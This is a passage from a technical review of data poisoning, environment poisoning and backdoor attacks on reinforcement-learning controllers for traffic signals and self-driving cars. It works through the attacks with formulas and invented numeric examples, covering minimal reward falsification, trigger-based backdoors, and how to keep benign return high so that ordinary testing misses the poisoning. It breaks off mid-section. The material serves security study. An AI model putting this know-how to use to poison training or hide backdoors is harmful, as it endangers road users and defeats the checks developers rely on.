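# Data poisoning and compromised training environments in reinforcement learning for transport

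## How transport controllers are trained and where an attacker could interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually learns to choose the actions that score higher. Companies use it to train driving software, and researchers have applied it to traffic signals, drones and cars that reduce stop-and-go waves in traffic. Most of this training takes place in a simulator or on recorded data, since a half-trained controller on a real road would cause accidents. The finished controller's behavior depends on the rewards, records and simulated roads it learned from, so a person who can alter those can change how a vehicle behaves months later without touching it.

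In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data from which a controller learns. In environment poisoning, an attacker alters the rewards or the dynamics (the rules by which one situation leads to the next) of the training environment. In an inference-time attack, an attacker interferes with the controller's inputs or surroundings only after training. Security researchers first studied such attacks on classifiers, programs that sort images or messages into categories. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, reviewed more than fifty papers and found that attacks on reinforcement learning borrow heavily from that older work.

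### A traffic signal that learns

Suppose a traffic signal controls the crossing of two roads. Every five seconds it can keep the current green or switch to the other road, with the goal of reducing delay. The state is the number of cars waiting on each approach, which road has the green, and how long it has had it. The signal receives an observation of the state, which can be wrong if a detector under the tarmac miscounts. The action is the choice to keep or switch. The reward is the score for one step, in this case the negative of the number of cars waiting. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions.

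A signal that looked only at the next reward would behave badly, because switching always costs something at first: the amber phase stops everybody. Training therefore aims at the return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that 12, 9 and 4 cars wait over the next three steps if the light switches, and 10, 12 and 14 if it stays green. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring everything after the third step, the return is −23.3 for switching and −32.1 for keeping the green. Switching therefore has the higher return, even though its immediate reward is lower.

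In this small example, those two totals are Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The signal has to estimate these values from experience. Some algorithms estimate Q-values and pick the action with the highest one. Others, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is common in the driving literature, adjust the policy directly. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than a second network, the critic, had predicted, and they limit how much the policy can change in one update.

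The formal model behind all this is the Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, a discount factor, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Its defining assumption is that the present state holds everything from the past that matters for the future. Under that assumption the best achievable Q-values satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation:

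Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the state that follows. The value of an action today thus contains the value of the best action tomorrow. This matters for security, because a false reward spreads backwards. If someone adds a bonus of 10 at one state, an action that leads there for certain gains 9, and the action before that gains 8.1 (provided the route to the bonus remains the best one available). An attacker who wants to change behaviour over a whole stretch of road may need to falsify only its end.

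In online training, the policy's own actions produce the data. For example, the policy switches a traffic signal, the simulator moves the cars, and the outcome is used in the next update. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states, actions and rewards) without taking any actions itself. Demontis and colleagues judged offline training the least used variety at the time, for lack of benchmarks, but promising because large driving datasets already exist. Offline records don't change, so an attacker needs only a single edit before training, but a defender can inspect them. Online data are generated during training, so the attacker has to control some part of the loop while it runs. However, the loop can amplify the interference, because a policy that has begun to prefer a falsely rewarded action will take it more often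 and collect more of the false reward.

### From recorded drives to weights in a vehicle

The policy is the last product of a training pipeline, which consists of the data, labels, reward code, simulator, learning algorithm, supplied models, machines and stored weights used to make it. *DriveZero* (He, Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system from the carmaker Xiaomi that illustrates the stages of such a pipeline. The system has two main parts. The teacher policy, DriveRL, learns in simulation from the exact positions of every road user. The student, DriveZero proper, sees only camera images and learns to copy the teacher's trajectories.

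The pipeline begins with 922,703 scenes that the Xiaomi team took from nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded real driving. DriveRL starts from random weights and does not imitate the human drivers in these scenes, but the logs still affect training in three ways. They set where each simulated scene starts, and they supply the goal points that the policy must reach, which come from the recorded car's later positions. In half of the simulated worlds, they also determine how the surrounding traffic moves. Falsified steering data would therefore have little effect, but a shifted position or a missing pedestrian would change the situations the policy trains on.

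Several people can tamper with the data at this stage. An annotator can mislabel objects, and so can whoever controls the labelling software, since much annotation is now automatic. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, describes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) how it extracts data from its fleet, categorises them with "advanced auto-labelers" and retrains its models. The host of a public dataset can change the files. In principle, a stranger could also influence the data by staging odd events in front of cars whose recordings will later be used for training, although the recordings would have to pass any selection the company applies.

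The next stage is training in simulation. DriveRL trained in 196,608 simulated worlds at once, spread over 96 graphics processors. Half of the worlds replay recorded traffic. In the other half, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front. A few cars ahead of the policy's car brake without warning, because sudden braking is rare in the recordings. A simple model of steering and acceleration moves the policy's car. A simulator developer can alter any of these, since each is code or a number in a settings file. A small change in how hard other cars brake would teach a policy to keep the wrong distance, and later tests in the same simulator would not reveal the error.

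Developers already vary such numbers on purpose through domain randomisation. They change the simulator during training (friction, sensor noise, delays, the behaviour of other drivers) so that the policy cannot rely on the quirks of one simulator and still works in the real world. The Xiaomi team applied this extensively for its road vehicles and also mixed in the flawed output of real onboard perception. Domain randomisation protects against accidental errors in a simulator, but its effect on deliberate ones is less clear. A poisoned setting within the usual range of variation looks like another random draw, and an attacker could also edit the ranges.

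The simulator's output then passes through the reward calculation. DriveRL's reward for one step is

r = h + (1 − d)(g + (1/110) × q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆)

Here h is a penalty for a serious event, with −1 for a collision and a base of −2 for leaving the road; d is 1 if that event ends the run and 0 otherwise; and g is a single bonus of 0.5 for coming within 1.5 metres of the goal. The six q terms score lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, curbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding, each from 0 to 1. These terms are multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes the product zero. A step of flawless driving earns at most 1/110, so one false bonus the size of g equals the reward for 55 such steps, or eleven seconds of flawless driving, before discounting.

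Leaving a term out of the reward also affects what a controller learns. The reported DriveRL reward contains no term for running a red light. In a separate experiment, the team trained a policy that received the state of the lights but had no red-light term, and measured a violation rate of 3.88 per cent, counting only scenes in which the human driver had complied. The team chose this design and examined it openly, but the code would look much the same if an insider had deleted the term.

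A reward can also come from a learned model, whose own training must then be protected too. One example is Waymo's Critic, which judges driving quality and, together with the simulator, powers the loop in which the driving policy trains, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The Critic, simulator and policy all derive from the same foundation model. This is efficient, but it means that one corrupted component could affect both the policy and the tools used to judge it.

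The learning algorithm uses rewards to adjust the controller's weights. DriveRL went through 2,400 rounds of PPO in about 21 hours. Anyone who administers the machines can interfere at this stage, and the machines often belong to someone other than the team doing the training. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a research project at Qualcomm, ran 64 copies of the CARLA driving simulator on 32 older graphics processors and the learning program on a separate cluster of newer ones, connected by encrypted tunnels. Encryption protects the link against outsiders on the network, but a simulator machine under an attacker's control could still send false rewards through the tunnel. Each processor ran two simulators, so an attacker who controlled one processor would control about 3 per cent of the training experience.

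Cloud providers concentrate this kind of access. Baidu's cloud division supplies chips, infrastructure, models and simulation platforms from development to mass production, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), and a Baidu executive said the division had supported over 20 million new cars with driver assistance in the previous year. Most of those cars may not use reinforcement learning, but the figure shows that many manufacturers may share one supplier.

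Ready-made models also bring outside suppliers into the training process. The CLEAR policy starts from InternVL3-1B, a publicly released vision and language model, and learns by imitation from 3.1 million samples before it goes through reinforcement learning. Its vision and language parts stay frozen during that last stage, so anything already in them remains. In the Xiaomi system, the camera student builds on four published vision models and uses the teacher's trajectories as its training targets, so its training treats the teacher's errors as correct answers.

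The last stage is storage and installation. The DriveRL policy has 5.7 million parameters, which take up about 23 megabytes at 32-bit precision, and nobody can tell how it will drive by inspecting them. An insider with access to the weight store, or to the server that sends updates to vehicles, could replace the file without interfering with any earlier stage. One version of DriveRL also uses the critic while driving. It samples up to 64 candidate actions, simulates each for five steps, and overrides the policy's first choice only if the critic's estimate for another action is better by a set margin. A corrupted critic could therefore influence the vehicle directly.

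Demontis and colleagues thought attackers were less likely to tamper with the training code than with sensors or surroundings. That may be true of outside attackers, but it is less reassuring when a dozen firms and several hundred employees have legitimate access to some part of the pipeline.

### Where reinforcement learning is in use

How much of this applies to vehicles already on the road depends on the company. Waymo is the clearest case. In its 2025 account, it states that its "inner learning loop" uses reinforcement learning to train the driving policy in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions. By August 2026, the company had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo also uses other training methods. It trains on improved versions of manoeuvres that its Critic has flagged in real traffic, and compresses large models into smaller ones that fit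 in the car.

A world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment changes, and it can serve as a simulator without any reinforcement learning taking place in it. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a network that generates artificial camera and lidar data for rare situations such as tornadoes, floods and an elephant on the road. Waymo describes using it to simulate how the driving software handles these situations and to provide a stricter safety benchmark, and does not mention reinforcement learning. Waymo does use reinforcement learning in simulation, but it is unclear from these accounts how much of that training happens inside the world model.

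Baidu's case is even less certain. The company presented its world model, Apollo World, on 3 November 2026, and press accounts differ about its purpose. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Baidu already uses it to test and validate its robotaxi service, Apollo Go. *用 AI 教 AI 开车，百度 Apollo World 世界模型亮相*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, gives the same purpose and adds that test results feed back into development. *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Baidu uses it for training. None of the three mentions reinforcement learning. The safest reading is that Apollo World tests the driving software and influences its next version. Compromising those tests would still be serious, though the mechanism would differ from a false reward. The same Reuters report describes Tesla's network as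 trained on video of human driving, which is imitation learning.

DriveRL is between research and deployment. The Xiaomi team retrained it on the company's own logs, ran it on a small fleet in real traffic, and describes a demonstration on a crowded urban road. Those cars used the teacher policy, which relies on separate detection and mapping software to represent the scene. They did not use the camera-only student that gives the project its name. CLEAR has run only in simulation, where reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a hard set of long CARLA routes from 0 to 25 per cent.

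Outside robotaxis, reinforcement learning in transport has mostly been limited to trials. In November 2022, researchers tested learned speed controllers on a highway near Nashville in a 100-car experiment meant to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. In 2023, a team in Zurich reported that a racing drone trained largely in simulation had beaten human champions. Most of the many studies on traffic signals run in simulators, and long-established adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS adjust their timings by other methods. Research on poisoning traffic signals therefore mostly attacks simulated versions of controllers that cities have not yet installed.

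### What an attacker may want and how to measure it

An attacker who can reach the pipeline may want general degradation, where the policy earns a low return in many kinds of situations. A poisoned traffic signal would then let queues grow on every approach. A second possible goal is a chosen policy, a particular behaviour that the attacker picks beforehand. For example, the signal might favour the road to one warehouse at all hours but otherwise behave sensibly. A third is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or a sequence of events. A signal with a backdoor might run normally for years but hold one road at red whenever its detectors reported a certain odd sequence of counts. The action that the attacker wants when the trigger is present is called the target action.

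Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that obeys stop signs except those with a yellow sticker. They also describe an intermediate case, a car that drives incorrectly only when it encounters a yellow car. This case belongs with chosen policies, but is limited to a small set of states. A backdoor like the sticker requires access to both the training and the place where the trigger must appear, while the yellow-car attack requires access only to the training because yellow cars are already on the road.

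Three measures recur in the experiments. The first is the poisoning rate, the share of training steps or trajectories that the attacker alters. It is meaningful only if the total is also given. A rate of 0.1 per cent would be about 920 of DriveRL's recorded scenes, which one person could edit. The same rate would be 52 million of the roughly 52 billion simulated steps in its whole training run, and only a program inside the training loop could alter that many.

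The attack success rate is the share of triggered situations in which the policy takes the target action. It overstates the effect of the poisoning if a clean policy would often have taken the same action. For example, a poisoned car might brake in 90 per cent of triggered situations, but an unpoisoned car might already brake in 40 per cent of them. The rate also does not measure harm, because a car can take the target action every time without hitting anything.

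Benign return is the return a poisoned policy earns when no trigger is present. An attacker who wants to degrade the policy generally tries to lower it, while one planting a backdoor tries to keep it as close as possible to a clean policy's return so that the policy passes its tests and is deployed in a vehicle.

### Why ordinary testing can miss a backdoor

Ordinary testing runs the policy through many typical and difficult situations and averages the scores. This average in effect estimates benign return, which the maker of a backdoor has taken care to preserve. Demontis and colleagues note more generally that a backdoored policy behaves as expected in most cases, so watching it reveals little.

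Tests are unlikely to reveal a rare trigger, even one that could occur by chance. If a trigger appears in a share p of scenes, the probability of meeting it at least once in N independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Xiaomi evaluated DriveRL on three nuPlan test sets with a total of 1,651 scenarios. If a trigger appears once in 100,000 scenes, the chance that at least one of those scenarios contains it is about 1.6 per cent. If the attacker has designed the trigger never to occur naturally, the chance is practically zero, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

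Even if the trigger appeared once and the car failed completely, the average score over all scenarios would fall by only about 0.06 points out of 100. Harmless changes to the training set-up moved the Xiaomi scores by far more, with four versions of one variant ranging from 92.24 to 93.11. Clean policies also fail sometimes. DriveRL's collision score on the hard test set with reactive traffic was 97.43 out of 100, so an engineer who saw one more crash would have reason to treat it as another ordinary failure.

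A backdoor can go undetected even in a highly realistic simulator. Raquel Urtasun, the founder of the self-driving company Waabi, claims a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent for its simulator, as reported in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The score compares how a vehicle drives in simulation with how it drives in reality. A backdoored policy could score very well because it would behave identically in both unless it encountered the trigger.

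An independent check during operation is more promising because it examines what the vehicle is about to do and doesn't require knowledge of the trigger. Waymo runs a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that violate them. Such a layer should stop a target action like swerving into oncoming traffic. It is less likely to catch one that is lawful in itself, such as a slow stop in a live lane. Waymo's layer also uses reinforcement learning, so its own training pipeline needs protection too.

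## Changing rewards or dynamics to teach a chosen policy

In policy poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards or dynamics of the training task so that the behaviour the attacker wants earns the highest return. The learning algorithm, working normally, then learns that behaviour. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, and the resulting traffic signal or car misbehaves in ordinary conditions. A test with the true rewards should therefore expose the problem, but the policy would score very well on a test that reuses the poisoned reward code or simulator.

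### The attacker's problem

The attacker starts with a target policy, written π†, which names an action π†(s) for every state s. In 2019, Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, expressed the search for the cheapest way to teach it as an optimisation problem. If r⁰ stands for the true rewards and r for the falsified ones, the attacker chooses r to

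minimise ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a,

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)).

The first line measures the size of the change. An attacker may use the sum of all changes, their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) or the largest single change, and which attack is smallest depends on that choice. The inequality requires the target action to beat every alternative by a margin ε. Without a margin, the target action could tie with another, and the learner might pick either.

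The last line is the Bellman equation, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. It uses the target action instead of the usual maximum over actions, which is valid because the inequality already gives the target action the highest Q-value. This substitution makes every constraint linear in the unknown rewards and Q-values, so standard software can find the smallest change to the rewards that works. An attacker who alters the dynamics changes P instead of r. That problem is harder because P multiplies Q and both are unknown.

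### An invented traffic signal

The numbers in this example are made up. A signal chooses between giving green to the main road and to the side road, and its discount factor is 0.9. The attacker wants it to always serve the main road. The table gives the true rewards and two ways to falsify them: a bonus on one main-road reward, or penalties on both side-road rewards.

| Side queue | Action | Next side queue | True reward | With the bonus | With the penalties |
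|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | main | long | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Short | side | short | −2 | −2 | −5.5 |
| Long | main | long | −6 | −2.05 | −6 |
| Long | side | short | −3 | −3 | −10.5 |

With the true rewards, the best policy serves the main road when the side queue is short and the side road when it is long. Its return is −19.47 from a short queue and −20.53 from a long one. Always serving the main road is much worse. Once the queue is long, the reward is −6 at every step, so the return is −6/(1 − 0.9) = −60 from a long queue and −1 + 0.9 × (−60) = −55 from a short one.

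To make "always main" optimal, the attacker has to ensure that no deviation from it earns a higher return. At a long queue, one side-road green followed by main-road greens for ever returns −3 + 0.9 × (−55) = −52.5, which is 7.5 better than the −60 from "always main". At a short queue, the same deviation returns −2 + 0.9 × (−55) = −51.5, which is 3.5 better than −55. Lowering the side-road reward by 7.5 at a long queue and 3.5 at a short queue therefore makes the returns equal, and lowering both further makes "always main" strictly better.

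The bonus works differently because the signal collects it repeatedly. A bonus of x at a long queue raises the return of "always main" there by x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x. A signal that deviates once misses the bonus for two steps, one while the queue clears and one while it grows back, so it gains only 8.1x. The attacker therefore needs 10x − 8.1x ≥ 7.5, or x ≥ 3.95. At a short queue, the condition is 9x − 8.1x ≥ 3.5, or x ≥ 3.89. For a margin of 0.1, the bonus must be 4 and the penalties 7.6 and 3.6.

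The penalties are larger than the bonus, but they rarely affect the logged rewards once the signal has learned the policy. A signal that always serves the main road never receives a side-road reward, so under the penalties every reward in its log is true. If it still tries a side-road green at one step in a hundred to keep exploring, the penalties would falsify about 100 rewards over 10,000 steps, by roughly 750 in total. The bonus would falsify about 9,800 rewards, by roughly 39,000 in total, and an engineer who compared rewards with queue counts would find a mismatch at almost every step.

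The comparison is different for recorded data, where a false entry stays in the file whether or not the finished policy ever repeats that action. With one record for each row of the table, the bonus is the smallest attack when measured by the sum of changes. Measured by Euclidean length, a mixture is smaller (3.40 against 3.95). It raises the −6 reward by 2.94 and lowers the other three rewards by between 0.90 and 1.10. Surprisingly, one of those three is a reward for the target policy itself. Lowering it makes a short queue less attractive, which also makes the side-road green that leads there less attractive.

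### Poisoning recorded rewards

Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the data and the learning method and can change every reward in a recorded dataset, but no states or actions. The victim estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the records, then computes the best policy for those estimates. If every combination of state and action occurs at least once in the data, the attacker can teach any target policy by choosing Q-values that rank the target action highest in each state and working backwards to the rewards that produce them. This guarantee assumes that the rewards have no upper or lower limit.

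Because the victim averages the rewards for each combination, an attacker can spread a change across many records or concentrate it in one. If a log contained 1,000 main-road greens at a long queue, the attacker could raise their average reward by 3.95 by adding 3.95 to every record or 3,950 to one. A range check would catch the single altered record.

Ma and colleagues also bounded the cost of the best attack:

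½(1 − γ) Δ n^(1/α) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) Δ T^(1/α)

Here T is the number of records and n is the smallest number of records for any combination of state and action. The exponent α is 1 for the sum of changes, 2 for Euclidean length and infinite for the largest single change, in which case both powers equal 1. The factor Δ is the largest amount by which another action beats the target action under the clean Q-values, plus the margin. In the signal example, without a margin, it is 24.47 − 20.53, or 3.95 using the unrounded values. The bounds therefore put the largest single change between 0.20 and 3.75, and the actual minimum is 1.97. An attacker can calculate Δ before changing anything. A defender can too, and could use it to see which harmful policies could be taught with the smallest changes.

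Their test closest to transport used a simulated vehicle, a point mass that moves in two dimensions under a steering force and friction. The victim was a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that assumes linear motion and a quadratic cost. It learned from 400 recorded steps and would normally drive the vehicle to the origin. The attack made it stop near the point (0, 1) instead, and the learned policy matched the target exactly. The changes to the rewards had a Euclidean length of 0.73, against 112.94 for the original rewards. This is about 0.04 per reward, compared with a typical reward size of about 5.6.

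This shows that a small, well-placed change can move a vehicle's destination, but the setting favoured the attacker. There was no traffic and no camera, and the victim fitted a simple formula whose form the attacker knew. Even so, the attacker could only target policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost, because a linear quadratic regulator cannot learn any others.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. In a task with two states, Ma and colleagues altered four rewards by 1 each and reversed the best policy. They also altered the four original rewards by 1 each using reward shaping, a legitimate technique that speeds up learning without changing the best policy. A check that measured only the distance from the original rewards could not tell the two datasets apart.

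### False cost signals during training

An online learner receives its rewards one at a time, possibly over a network. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an attacker who falsifies these rewards, which they write as costs to minimise. They call an attack "stealthy" if it always falsifies the cost of a given state and action in the same way, although such an attack is not necessarily hard to detect. Under a stealthy attack with bounded costs, Q-learning still converges, but to the Q-values of the falsified task, so the training curves would appear to settle normally.

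Huang and Zhu proved that a change of size c in the costs moves the final Q-values by at most c/(1 − γ). So every target policy other than the optimal one has a robust region around the true costs, and no falsification within that region can teach the policy. The region's radius is (1 − γ) times the distance from the true Q-values to the nearest ones that favour the target. For the invented signal, the radius is 0.20 when measured by the largest single change, the same as the lower bound above. No attack that keeps every change below 0.20 can succeed, but this guarantee is conservative, because the smallest successful attack needs a change of 1.97. The guarantee also weakens for controllers that give more weight to future costs, because 1 − γ shrinks as γ approaches 1.

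They also gave an exact condition. If J(s) is the total discounted cost of following the target policy from s under the falsified costs, the attack works if and only if every other action a costs more than

J(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′).

For a side-road green at a long queue this is 60 − 0.9 × 55 = 10.5, the penalised value in the table.

Some attackers can falsify costs only in certain states. Huang and Zhu derived a test, based only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, that identifies cases in which this access is enough to teach the chosen policy whatever the true costs are. In the signal example, suppose the attacker can change only the rewards at a short queue and lowers them by slightly more than 8.33 for a main-road green and 4.33 for a side-road green. The rewards at a short queue are now so low that the signal learns to leave the long queue in place. Once trained,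 it remains at the long queue, where every reward is true, so an engineer who checked only the rewards in the state where the signal misbehaves would find nothing wrong.

False costs can also distort a learner's estimates of returns, such as those made by the critic in PPO. Huang and Zhu tested a related method on a chain of 20 states, using a formula with three adjustable numbers instead of 20 separate estimates. Raising the cost in the last state from 1 to 20 also made the estimates for many other states badly wrong.

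### Changing the dynamics

An attacker who cannot change the rewards may still control how the simulator responds to actions, though this can require broader changes. In the signal example with true rewards, suppose the attacker makes side-road greens useless, so that a long queue always stays long. A side-road green followed by "always main" would then return −3 + 0.9 × (−60) = −57, still better than the −60 from "always main" alone. The attacker would also have to falsify the effect of main-road greens. If main-road greens always left the side queue short, "always main" would return −15 from a long queue, against −16.5 for a useless side-road green first. But the simulator would then show side queues vanishing while their light was red, which anyone watching could notice.

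Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues published an attack that alters transition probabilities in 2020. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes its targets as learners that maximise their average reward in cyclic tasks with no final state. Running a traffic signal around the clock fits that kind of task better than a car journey. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the environment and the learner.

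Xu and colleagues wanted an attack that works without knowledge of the learner. Their attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent. At intervals it observes the victim's current policy and adjusts the environment. It is penalised for both the policy's distance from the target and the environment's distance from its natural dynamics. It trains on a stand-in learner before attacking the real one. They reason that the environment determines which policy is best, and the algorithm mostly affects how quickly a learner finds it.

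Xu and colleagues tested their attack on small grids representing hilly terrain, where the attacker changed the height of cells to alter the chance that a move succeeded. When the attacker knew the victim's algorithm, the victim took the desired action in 95 per cent of the target states. Two versions of an earlier reward attack reached 85 and 40 per cent, though the comparison did not measure changes to rewards and terrain on a common scale. Attacks developed against one of three simple algorithms exceeded 80 per cent against the others within 3,000 steps. The attacker still knew how the terrain affected movement, and the researchers described the test tasks as "quite simplistic".

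Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, dropped that assumption as well. Their attacker can only adjust the environment's settings and watch the victim's states and actions. A neural network compresses these observations into a short summary, which the attacker compares with a summary of the behaviour it wants. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags, the attacker controlled the wind and wanted the craft to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps. It could revise the wind every 80 training episodes. A learner using PPO matched the desired behaviour by more than 90 per cent within three revisions, and a slower algorithm needed ten. The poisoned policies still hovered after the wind returned to normal.

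Of the dynamics attacks, this one makes the most realistic assumptions about what the attacker knows, but its changes were large. In the grid task, it succeeded completely with deviations of 40 to 54 per cent from the natural settings. Xu and colleagues describe these figures as the share of settings altered, but the figures are in a constant ratio to the reported Euclidean distances, which suggests that they measure distance relative to the largest permitted change. Either way, comparing the settings with the original file would reveal the attack.

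### Altering the actions

An attacker can also intercept the learner's action and replace it before it reaches the environment. For example, when the learner chooses to brake gently, the attacker sends the simulator a command to brake hard, and the learner attributes the result to gentle braking. Liu and Lai (2021) studied this case in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, for tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps per episode.

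Their attacker leaves the target action alone and replaces any other choice with the worst available action. Every alternative then looks as bad as the worst action, so the target policy appears optimal. The attack works on learners with low regret, where regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over training. If the regret after T steps is at most R(T), the expected number of altered actions is at most R(T)/Δmin, where Δmin is the smallest gap, across all states, between the values of the target action and the worst action. If regret grows with the square root of T, training for 100 times as many steps raises this limit only tenfold.

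The gap must be positive, which excludes any target policy that takes the worst action in some state. In the signal example, "always main" fails this condition because both alternatives to it are better, so the attacker has nothing worse to substitute. The attacker could at most turn every side-road green into a main-road green, which would make the two choices equal but not make "main" preferable. Control over actions is therefore weaker than control over rewards, which can easily teach this policy.

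That version of the attack requires the attacker to know the environment. Liu and Lai also designed a version that estimates the worst actions from observation. Against a particular Q-learning algorithm, the amount of tampering it needs grows only with the logarithm of the training time.

### Tasks that resist reward poisoning

Many learners describe situations by a set of features, such as queue length or speed, and estimate how much each feature matters. One false reward then affects their estimates for every situation with similar features, including those where the attacker wants the estimates to stay the same. This can limit attacks that would look unstoppable if each reward could change independently and without limit.

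Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, studied reward poisoning in linear MDPs, where each combination of state and action has a list of d features φ(s, a), and both rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. The reward at step h of an episode is φ(s, a)·θₕ, where θₕ is a list of weights. They call a task attackable if an attacker can make any learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero follow the target policy in nearly all episodes, while the average amount of reward tampering per episode also shrinks towards zero.

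Their test looks for false weights θ†ₕ that give the target policy the largest possible margin ε, under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action beats every other action by at least ε.
- The reward for each target action in those states stays exactly as it was.
- The false weights stay within a fixed size, ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d.

The task is attackable if and only if the largest margin is positive. The second condition keeps the total amount of tampering small, for the same reason that the penalties on the invented signal seldom appear. The attacker intervenes only when the learner deviates from the target policy, and the learner deviates less and less often once that policy appears optimal.

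Another invented example shows how a task can resist such an attack. A traffic signal chooses a green of 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and its learner assumes that value is a linear function of green length. An attacker cannot make it prefer 20 seconds, because a straight line has its highest point at one end. This remains true when the learner accounts for future rewards, since Q-values in a linear MDP are also linear in the features. If the learner kept a separate estimate for each length, the attacker could lower the estimates for 10 and 30 seconds.

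Resistance can also come from features that many situations share. Fixing the reward of the target action in one state puts one constraint on the weights. If the target actions across all visited states involve enough different combinations of features, these constraints determine the weights completely, so the attacker cannot alter the rewards of other actions. This cannot happen in a table with a separate entry for every state and action, because the attacker can still change the entries for the other actions. A limit on how far each reward can change protects such a learner instead, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that an earlier threshold for this case follows from their result.

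"Resistant" here means only that at least one learner withstands attacks whose total manipulation grows more slowly than the length of training. An attack whose manipulation grows in proportion to training might still succeed. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defences, and a different learner in the same environment might be vulnerable. When the attacker does not know the environment and must estimate it, a failed search for an attack is even weaker evidence of resistance, because another method might succeed.

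Most driving tasks are not linear, so the practical value of the result depends on how well it holds for tasks that are only approximately linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained networks to produce approximately linear features for three standard control tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a running robot and a pendulum. For each task, they collected 100 versions that their test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as resistant, then attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes. By two measures of success, attacks worked on 97 to 100 per cent of the vulnerable versions and failed on 88 to 95 per cent of the resistant ones.

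The same task could be vulnerable or resistant, depending on which features the network happened to learn. The paper concludes that the test predicts success in the original environments, but its theoretical section acknowledges that no guarantee may hold there. The more cautious statement has better support. In a network like Xiaomi's DriveRL, internal features change throughout training, so a favourable test result at one point would not show that the policy remained safe later.

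## Planting a backdoor through rewards and training records

An attacker plants a backdoor by altering a small share of the training steps so that the policy learns both its normal task and to take the target action whenever the trigger appears.

### How a policy learns to respond to a trigger

The attacker adds the trigger to some of the observations in the training records and changes the rewards or recorded actions beside them.

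For example, the trigger for a traffic signal could be a count of 99 cars on the side road, more than the road can hold, and the target action could be giving the main road a green light. In a few records, the attacker replaces the true count with 99, then raises the reward if the signal gave the main road a green light and lowers it otherwise. The learning algorithm processes these records like any others, and because a count of 99 appears only with false rewards, a neural network can learn to give the main road a green light at that count and still respond normally to ordinary counts.

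Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, express the attacker's two objectives as

maximise the average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) over states s, and

minimise the average of |V⁺(s) − V(s)| over states s.

Here δ(s) is state s with the trigger added, a⁺ is the target action, and π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) is the probability that the poisoned policy takes it. V⁺(s) and V(s) are the expected returns of the poisoned policy and a clean policy from state s in the original task. The first objective is a high attack success rate, and the second is a benign return close to that of a clean policy. They conflict because the same network has to learn both the triggered and the normal behaviour. The false rewards must be strong enough for the trigger to work but not so strong that they distort normal behaviour.

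### Fixed rewards on a few steps

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Jha and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first demonstrations of such a backdoor, in policies that play Atari games. At each step marked with the trigger, the attacker replaced the reward with +1 if the policy took the target action and −1 otherwise. Poisoning as little as 0.025 per cent of the training data, or one step in 4,000, was enough to plant the backdoor. The policies played almost as well as clean ones until the trigger appeared, and then their performance collapsed.

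In the weak version of TrojDRL, the attacker changes only observations and rewards. In the strong version, the attacker also makes the policy take the target action at some marked steps, so that the policy receives the false reward more often. Kiourti and colleagues also tested untargeted attacks, in which the trigger makes the policy perform badly rather than take one particular action. These attacks got past defences that assumed a single target action.

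### Choosing the most damaging states

TrojDRL spreads its marked steps evenly over training, and many of them teach the policy nothing harmful. In the bat-and-ball game Breakout, for instance, a wrong move at the very start hardly affects the outcome. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, therefore rank states by how much the target action would cost there:

attack value = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, target action)

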